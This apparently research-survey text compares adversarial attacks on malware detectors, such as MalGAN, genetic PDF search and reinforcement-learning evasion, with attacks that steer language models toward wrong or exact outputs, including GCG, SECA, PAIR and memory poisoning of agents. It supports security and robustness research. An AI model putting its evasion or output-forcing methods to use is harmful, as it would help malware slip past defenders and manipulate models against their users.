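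Malware is easier to change than text in one respect, because a program can contain material it never uses, whereas a reader sees every word of a text. The closest equivalent in text is the sentence T3 adds, which made reviews harder for people to rate correctly. Checking that a changed program still works is also easier than checking that a changed text keeps its meaning. Researchers can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing suspicious files, but checking meaning usually takes human readers.

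### The survey behind the exception

Belinkov and Glass cite a survey by Yuan and colleagues, whose table of applications includes five malware studies. The table marks all five as targeted and four as black-box. The four black-box studies used reinforcement learning on Windows programs, genetic search on PDF files, and generative networks that produced either program features or internet domain names. The white-box study attacked a detector for Android apps.

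The four black-box attacks that Yuan and colleagues label targeted are not strong evidence against the claim that targeted attacks need the model's parameters. A malware detector has only two classes, and by their own account this makes targeted and non-targeted attacks the same. Their table also applies the label inconsistently. It marks as non-targeted an attack that deletes words from reviews until a sentiment classifier changes its output, although sentiment analysis usually has two classes as well. The difference seems to come from how researchers describe their aims, since malware researchers want a file to "be judged benign" and sentiment researchers want to cause an error.

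Several of the detectors were built from decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, although the survey presents these studies as attacks on deep learning. A tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Even an attacker who knows every parameter therefore needs a search without gradients or a substitute model.

### MalGAN

In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) describe MalGAN, which trains one neural network to disguise malware and another to imitate the detector. They collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, and represented each by 160 features. A feature is 1 if the program uses a particular system function and 0 if it doesn't.

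The disguising network, called the generator, can add features but not remove them, because removing a function might break the program. Suppose there are only five features, the malware has (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the generator outputs (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). The result is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), which keeps both original features and adds two. The generator also receives ten random numbers, so it can produce different disguises for the same program.

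Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator proposes additions to a batch of malicious feature lists.
2. The real detector labels the results, together with a batch of benign lists.
3. The substitute detector learns to predict those labels.
4. The generator learns to lower the substitute's probability that its lists are malicious.

The last step needs a gradient, which can't pass through features that are strictly 0 or 1. The generator therefore uses numbers between 0 and 1 during this step and rounds them to produce the final list. Guo and colleagues' attack on text similarly selects real words only at the end.

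Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six detectors, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. When MalGAN and the detectors learned from different programs, the detectors caught 92% to 95% of the original malware in the test set but at most 2.1% of the altered lists. Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on altered lists ten times in a row. Each time, it caught all of them, but MalGAN evaded it completely after one more round of training.

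A simpler attack trained a substitute once, on ordinary programs, and used its gradient to add one feature at a time. It did much worse than MalGAN, with the random forest still detecting 91% of the altered test lists. Hu and Tan think the altered lists looked so unlike ordinary programs that the substitute no longer predicted the forest's classifications. MalGAN's substitute, by contrast, keeps learning from the generator's latest output.

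Hu and Tan also compare MalGAN with Grosse and colleagues' white-box attack on Android apps, which succeeded on 40% to 84% of malware. The comparison doesn't show that an attacker does better without the detector's parameters, because Grosse and colleagues used different data and limited the number of added features, while MalGAN's training has no penalty for adding many. MalGAN also produces only feature lists, so working programs might not match its near-perfect evasion rate.

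*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes later variants, including one that prepares the attacker's and the detector's feature lists from different data. It also describes GAPGAN, a related method that changes a file's bytes instead of a feature list.

### Genetic search on PDF files

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, produced real files. They attacked two detectors of malicious PDFs, PDFrate (a random forest) and Hidost (designed to resist evasion). Their search resembles Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm for text, but without crossover. It randomly changes a population of 48 variants, using pieces of benign documents, and favours variants that the detector scores as less malicious.

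A sandbox ran each variant to check that it still contacted the same internet addresses as the original. Variants that failed this check received the lowest possible score, and the search replaced them. A search guided only by the detector's score would favor variants that had become harmless. Attacks on text can fail in the same way when an edit changes the correct label.

The search found a working variant for all 500 files against both detectors. With at most 20 generations, it could test about 960 variants per file. Against PDFrate, 155 files needed only one change, while others needed hundreds. The attack on PDFrate took about a week on one desktop computer and produced 16,985 successful variants.

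The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the sandbox. Xu and colleagues argue that this is a limit of the experiment, not of the attack.

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) also reached 100% evasion against PDFrate and Hidost, but without using their scores. The attacker changes a file step by step and counts the steps until the detector's label changes and until the file loses its malicious behaviour. The attacker uses these counts in place of the missing score, because a file is closer to success if its label changes early and its malicious behaviour survives longer. The attack outperformed earlier ones that used the detector's scores.

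### Reinforcement learning on Windows programs

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, gave their attacker only the detector's label. The attacker was an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, and it chose from changes meant to preserve a Windows program's behaviour. It received a reward of 10 if the detector labelled the result benign and 0 otherwise. After training on up to 50,000 changes, the agent could make up to ten changes to disguise each new file.

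The table compares the agent with random choices from the same set of changes. Each group had 200 test files, minus any that the detector already missed.

| Type of malware | Success of the trained agent | Success of random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The gaps are two to six files per group, which could easily be chance. The agent therefore learned little that helped it, and most of its success came from the changes available to it. Random changes also did well against commercial products. For the mixed collection, they lowered the median number of antivirus engines that flagged a file from 54 of 65 to 16, while the agent's changes lowered it to 26.

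When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the files that evaded detection, only eight worked properly, even though they had designed every change not to break the program. Even the attack's low success rate may overstate its effectiveness, because the agent used features much like the detector's.

Later agents did better. *MERLIN* (2022) reports success rates of 100% against MalConv and 98% against Grayscale, both neural detectors. Against Ember, a detector built from decision trees, its first learning method succeeded 67% of the time and its second 74%. The second method also raised success against a commercial antivirus product from 30% to 70%. These detectors are at least four years old, so the figures don't show how current products would perform.

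### Detectors that read system calls

Some malware detectors run a program and record its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. The record is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so these detectors resemble text classifiers more than other malware detectors do. Many use the same kinds of neural network, such as LSTMs.

In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack…*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) used a single substitute network to attack 14 malware detectors that classify programs by their API calls. To train the substitute, they had the target detector label 70 recorded call sequences. They then used the substitute's gradient to create new sequences near its decision boundary, had the detector label those too, and repeated this until they had 2,240. To disguise a program, they inserted calls that have no effect, choosing each one with a method adapted from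 Papernot and colleagues' attack on film reviews.

The attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of malware against the neural detectors, but on only about 70% against three simpler detectors (a support vector machine, logistic regression and boosted decision trees). Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the fact that the simpler detectors' decision boundaries differ more from the substitute's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time against a random forest, which is also very different from a neural network.

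Much of the attack's success didn't depend on the substitute model. Random changes got 50% of malware past one of the neural detectors, compared with 96% for the full attack. All 18,000 altered programs were checked and still made their original calls in the original order. Most attacks on text are checked less thoroughly.

In *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, Hu and Tan (2017) trained one network to generate the extra calls and another to serve as a substitute for the detector. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this attack succeeded 88% of the time against an LSTM, compared with 99.99% for their own, although the two teams used different data.

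*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018) measured how much seeing a detector's score helps an attacker. Its attack succeeded about 98% of the time with the score and 88% with only the label, so hiding the score prevented few attacks.

### What the attackers knew

None of these attackers needed the parameters, but most knew something else about the detector:

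| Attack | What the attacker read | What else the attacker knew | Check that the file still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGAN | Label | The full list of features | None, since it produced no files |
| Xu and colleagues, on PDFs | Score | Roughly which features the detector used | Sandbox run of every variant |
| Anderson and colleagues | Label | Nothing required | Ten files, of which eight worked |
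| Rosenberg and colleagues | Label | Which calls the detector recorded, and how it encoded them | Comparison of calls before and after |

Park and Yener define a black-box attacker as one who knows only the detector's inputs and outputs, not its features. By that definition, Hu and Tan's MalGAN and the attack by Rosenberg and colleagues are "gray box" because the attacker knows the features. Hu and Tan say an attacker could discover the features by changing one kind at a time and observing the detector's output, but in their experiments they assumed the attacker already knew them.

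Anderson and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker can see the model's score, even if they know nothing about the model's structure. By this definition, the search on PDF files wouldn't count as black-box.

Text attackers need such knowledge less because they can see the words a classifier takes as input, although they may not know how it splits them into tokens.

### Whether "targeted" is the right label

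The studies above show that attackers can cause errors without access to the detector's parameters, which Belinkov and Glass never disputed. But "benign" is the only wrong label for malware, so these studies don't show whether an attacker can pick a particular wrong answer out of several.

Transfer is also easier with only two labels, because a disguised malicious program that fools a detector must be labelled benign. This probably helps explain why the attack by Rosenberg and colleagues transferred so well, though they could also add calls freely and check each result with the real detector.

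"Benign" may be an especially easy label to reach. Most files on a computer are harmless, so detectors use high thresholds to avoid false alarms. Anderson and colleagues set theirs at 0.9, which flagged about 1% of benign files and 90% of malicious ones. If a malicious file scores 0.93, its score needs to drop by only a little over 0.03 for it to pass as benign. To get a harmless file with a score of 0.10 flagged, an attacker would have to raise its score by 0.80.

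### Aiming at a malware family

Other classifiers sort malware into families of related programs, so an attacker can choose which wrong family to aim for. For example, an attacker who wants analysts to attribute an attack to the wrong hacking group needs the classifier to output a particular family, not just any wrong one.

In *Deceiving Portable Executable Malware Classifiers into Targeted Misclassification with Practical Adversarial Samples*, Kucuk and Yan (2020) tried to make classifiers assign a program to a family chosen in advance. They started from one sample of Rbot, a malicious program with public source code, and produced altered versions that still worked. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against a classifier based on machine instructions, 83.3% against one based on the system functions a program uses, and 91.7% against one based on system calls.

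This attack is fully targeted, and it meets a stricter test than MalGAN because it produces real programs. But the evidence comes from a single piece of malware, and the three percentages are exactly what 9, 10 and 11 successes in 12 attempts would give, so each may rest on very few trials. Having the source code also makes a program much easier to change, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that many users of malware have only the finished file.

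The success rates also don't show whether such an attack needs the classifier's parameters. According to *A Malware Classification Survey on Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2023), Kucuk and Yan attacked decision trees, random forests and support vector machines. The parameters of decision trees and random forests wouldn't provide a useful gradient, but an attacker could still use them to find changes that lead to the chosen family.

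### What carries over to text

The search methods transfer to text better than the success rates do. Genetic search works on both PDFs and sentences, and a text attacker could retrain the substitute model on the attack's own output, as MalGAN does. Counting steps until the label changes would be harder to adapt to targeted attacks with many classes. With ten classes, most sequences of changes would end at a wrong label other than the chosen one, giving the attacker little information about the distance to the chosen label.

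Rosenberg and colleagues tested their method on text, using film reviews that each had one of two labels. It changed the output for every review by adding an average of 11 words, while Papernot and colleagues' method needed 51 in the same test. Papernot and colleagues had reported an average of nine changed words, so the two tests can't have been alike. Adding words also changes a review more than adding system calls changes a program, because a call with no effect leaves the program's behaviour as it was, while 11 words chosen to make a review look negative may well make it a negative review.

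## Choosing the output of a language model

A language model generates its output one token at a time, so it can give an enormous number of wrong answers, whereas a malware detector can give only one wrong label. An attacker can therefore set a language model a target as loose as any mistake or as strict as a particular sentence.

### A range of goals

Suppose that someone asks a model for the value of p in 24 = 2p, an example from *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The correct answer is 12. An attacker who rewords the question might have any of these goals:

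| Goal | Outputs that would count as a success |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | "8", "p is 24", "There isn't enough information" |
| Any answer with a stated property, here a claim that the question has no answer | "There isn't enough information", "I can't work this out" |
| One chosen answer, 8 | "8", "p is 8", "It must be eight" |
| One exact string | "The answer is 8." |

As with labels, narrowing the attacker's goal never makes it easier to achieve, because the chance of success is the total probability of all the outputs that meet the goal.

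An output can have a stated property without being wrong. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looks for 20 tokens that, when added after a prompt, make Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answer in German. The answer "p ist 12" would meet that goal and still be correct.

Some authors use "target" for the model under attack. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) changes multiple-choice questions so that one chosen model fails while others still answer correctly. Any wrong option counts as a success, so the attack is non-targeted in the sense used here.

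### The loss on an exact string

To produce a string, the model has to pick every token in it, one after another. The string's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the input x and the tokens already written. The loss is the sum of their negative logarithms:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the string. If there are ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the model writes the whole string 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%, and the loss is 6.93. If each has a probability of 0.9, the model writes the string about 35% of the time and the loss is 1.05. Longer strings need higher probabilities per token, since the model writes a string of 50 tokens at 0.9 each only 0.5% of the time.

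These percentages apply when the model samples each token by its probability. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most likely token, so a string whose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.51 appears every time. A string with nine tokens at 0.99 and a tenth at 0.01 almost certainly never appears, because some other token will be more likely at the tenth position. Yet its total loss is 4.70, lower than the first string's 6.73. An attacker who compares inputs only by total loss could therefore choose the wrong one.

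### Why exact strings are hard to reach

Under greedy decoding, each input gives one output, so an attacker can't obtain more outputs than there are allowed inputs. If each word has 12 possible substitutes, a 20-word text has about 2 × 10²² versions. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-token strings, so the attacker can produce at most one in 3 × 10²² of them. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish no attacker would want, and sensible ones are probably easier to produce. But a strict limit on edits still rules out most exact targets, whatever the attacker knows about the model.

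Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a similar limit for attackers who can replace the words of a prompt with arbitrary embeddings. A transformer calculates with limited precision, so it can tell apart only a finite number of prompts of a given length. They show that the length of the longest reachable strings grows in proportion to prompt length. Beyond a threshold length, the share of strings that any prompt can produce falls exponentially as the strings get longer.

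Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker needs to make a model output an exact string. He could force up to 1,000 tokens of output by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each bit of output required roughly 16 to 25 bits of control over the activations, and controlling input tokens was about as efficient per bit. At that rate, an attacker would need about 160 to 250 freely chosen input tokens to force a ten-token string. The ratio may be different for newer models.

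Attackers have nevertheless made models output exact strings when they could use any input text. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) made LLaMA2-7b-chat return a particular web address by sending it Chinese characters that are gibberish to Chinese speakers. They found the characters with GCG, a white-box search related to HotFlip.

### When one string is a poor stand-in

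Most attackers want a result, such as the answer 8, and don't mind how the model words it. But a gradient search needs a single number to lower, so attackers often pick one string to represent the result and use the model's loss on that string. Suppose a model could give the answer 8 in 200 wordings, each with a probability of 0.2%. It would answer 8 in 40% of cases, but the loss on any one wording would be 6.2, high enough to suggest that the attack had failed.

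Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, wanted models to give any answer that a supplied passage did not support, but several of their attacks instead raised the probability of the string "Unable to answer". This could be expected to produce refusals rather than false statements, and 56% of the failures from one such attack did involve a refusal, a hedge or a claim of insufficient information. The string can't be the only cause, though, because the rate on the same models was 44% for an attack without a target string and only 40% for GCG, which used the string.

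The stand-in target can also fall short of the goal. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tries to make models write very long answers. The longest of several sampled answers was often too short to use as the target, so the attack first had to find prompts that produced longer answers. For the German goal, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses a pattern of activations as its target. Putting that pattern directly into the model produced German on only 90% of 30 prompts, so even a suffix that reproduced it perfectly would probably fail sometimes.

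### Rewording a question

SECA uses a target of one token. The model sees a multiple-choice question with four options and has to name a letter and then explain its choice. The attacker aims for the most likely wrong letter:

1. One language model rewords the question in several ways.
2. The attacker reads how likely each version makes the target letter.
3. A second language model checks whether the more promising versions still mean the same as the original.
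4. The attacker keeps the best three and repeats the process up to 30 times.

With the published settings, this means scoring up to 270 versions of each question. Liang and colleagues compared SECA with GCG on questions for which the models originally favoured the correct answer. They then sampled 30 answers to each final question. The table shows how often at least one answer contained both a wrong choice and a false or unfaithful explanation.

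| Model | Original question | SECA, using token probabilities | GCG, using the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

GCG did worse than leaving the question unchanged, even though it could test up to 9,600 candidates. It began by adding a meaningless suffix that made the target letter less likely, and never fully recovered from this drop. An attacker with access to the parameters could have kept the original question, so the result reflects this version of GCG more than how useful that access is.

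SECA's own rates may be too high because its checker was lenient. In a test, two human annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the rewordings that the checker had accepted.

Sharma and colleagues adapted both attacks, and others, to questions about a supplied passage. The attacker may reword only the question, and any answer unfaithful to the passage counts as a successful attack. The figures below are averages over three datasets and five models.

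| Attack | What the attacker reads | Models | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, limited to similar words | Parameters | Open | 11% |
| AutoDAN, which swaps synonyms | Token probabilities | Open | 2% |
| SECA | Token probabilities | Open | 34% |
| PAIR, which rewords whole questions | Text | Open | 21% |
| PAIR | Text | Closed | 27% |
| SECA, with a judge's score | Text | Closed | 35% |

The kinds of changes an attacker can make to the question seem to matter more here than access to the parameters. PAIR did better than GCG on the same open models with less information, seemingly because a language model can restructure the whole sentence, while GCG could only replace single tokens with similar ones. Sharma and colleagues don't give query counts, so some of the difference could come from how much each method searched.

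Attacks succeeded most often on a dataset with deliberately false passages, where SECA reduced GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers from 72% to 22%. Some of the unfaithful answers may be true, because an answer counts as unfaithful when the model ignores a false passage and answers from its own knowledge.

### Fewer queries with a trained attacker

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of BERT to suggest replacement tokens that work well against a particular model. The reward during training is the drop in the correct label's probability. To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK finds the three tokens that matter most, then tries up to 40 replacements for each.

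They tested it against BERT classifiers on SNLI and on MNLI, which has the same three labels but more varied texts. Any wrong label counts as a success. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | SNLI, accuracy and queries | MNLI (matched), accuracy and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Scores | 2.0%, 13 | 0.9%, 15 |
| The same attack without training | Scores | 5.7%, 18 | 3.0%, 14 |
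| BERT-ATTACK | Scores | 5.7%, 16 | 7.9%, 19 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 4.0%, 60 | 9.6%, 78 |
| Four hard-label attacks | Labels | 1.3%, 1,000 | 2.9%, 1,000 |

The query counts exclude queries made during training, which is fair for an attacker who has many texts to change or a free copy of the model to practise on. Most of the damage doesn't depend on training, since the untrained version already reduced accuracy to 3–6%.

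Lost accuracy is a non-targeted measure because it counts any wrong output as a success. In one example, Chen and colleagues replaced a full stop with the letter "g", so that a sentence ended in "peopleg". BERT's output changed from entailment (92% confidence) to neutral (58%). An attacker who wanted the output to be contradiction would have failed. The reward could instead be based on the probability of contradiction, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

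### What a service reveals

Some commercial services return probabilities, although Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) argue in *Confidence Elicitation* that attacks using them are unrealistic because commercial language models return only text. Liang and colleagues measured how SECA changed the target letter's probability in GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, which they could reach only through OpenAI's programming interface. Averaged over 16 subjects, the share of questions on which a single sampled answer was wrong and came with a false explanation rose from under 1% to 18% for GPT-4o-Mini and to about a quarter for GPT-4.1-Nano.

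SECA typically made the target letter several thousand times more likely in GPT-4o-Mini. An attacker who saw only text would miss much of this increase. If the letter's probability rose from 0.001% to 1%, the attacker would still need about 100 replies, on average, to see it once.

Token probabilities are less useful for a long string if the service gives them only for the model's own reply. If the model began its reply with "p", the attacker might learn that "The" had a 20% chance of coming first, but can't see how likely "answer" would have been after "The".

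An attacker who receives only text can ask the model to rate its confidence. Formento and colleagues request up to 20 guesses at a text's label, then ask for a confidence in each, from "Lowest" (one point) to "Highest" (five). Suppose a model labels the election story World three times, at four points each, and Business twice, at three points each. If we ignore some small constants in the formula, World has 12 of the 18 points, or 67%. The attacker keeps a synonym if it lowers this share.

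This attack needed fewer queries and succeeded more often than SSPAttack, a leading hard-label attack, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The attack was non-targeted, but a targeted attacker could use the same replies to track Business. Sports would be harder to target because it gets no points until the model guesses it.

A model's numerical confidence ratings can be too coarse to guide an attack. When *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) had a model rate its confidence about an image from 1 to 100, the replies took only a few values, such as 5 and 95. Asking the model which of two images was less likely to contain a dog worked well enough to guide the search. A targeted attacker could ask which of two texts looks more like a sports report, but this test covered only the non-targeted question.

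### Aiming for one wrong answer

Few of these studies measure how often a model gives a wrong answer chosen in advance. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) tries to make models choose option C in a quiz by adding five examples that favour C to an agent's memory, the stored text it consults when answering. This raised the share of C answers by at most 1.02 percentage points for GPT 5.4 Mini and 1.82 for GPT-4o Mini. Misleading feedback with one retry had a larger effect, especially on the open models Gemma2-9B and Phi3-14B. *TFL* (2026) obtains chosen false answers by flipping bits in the model's stored parameters, so its attack doesn't use adversarial examples.

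SECA searches for one wrong letter but counts any wrong letter as a success. Liang and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers gave the target letter, which would have allowed a direct comparison of targeted and non-targeted success. The comparison would still have covered only an easy case, because they always targeted the wrong option to which the model already assigned the highest probability.
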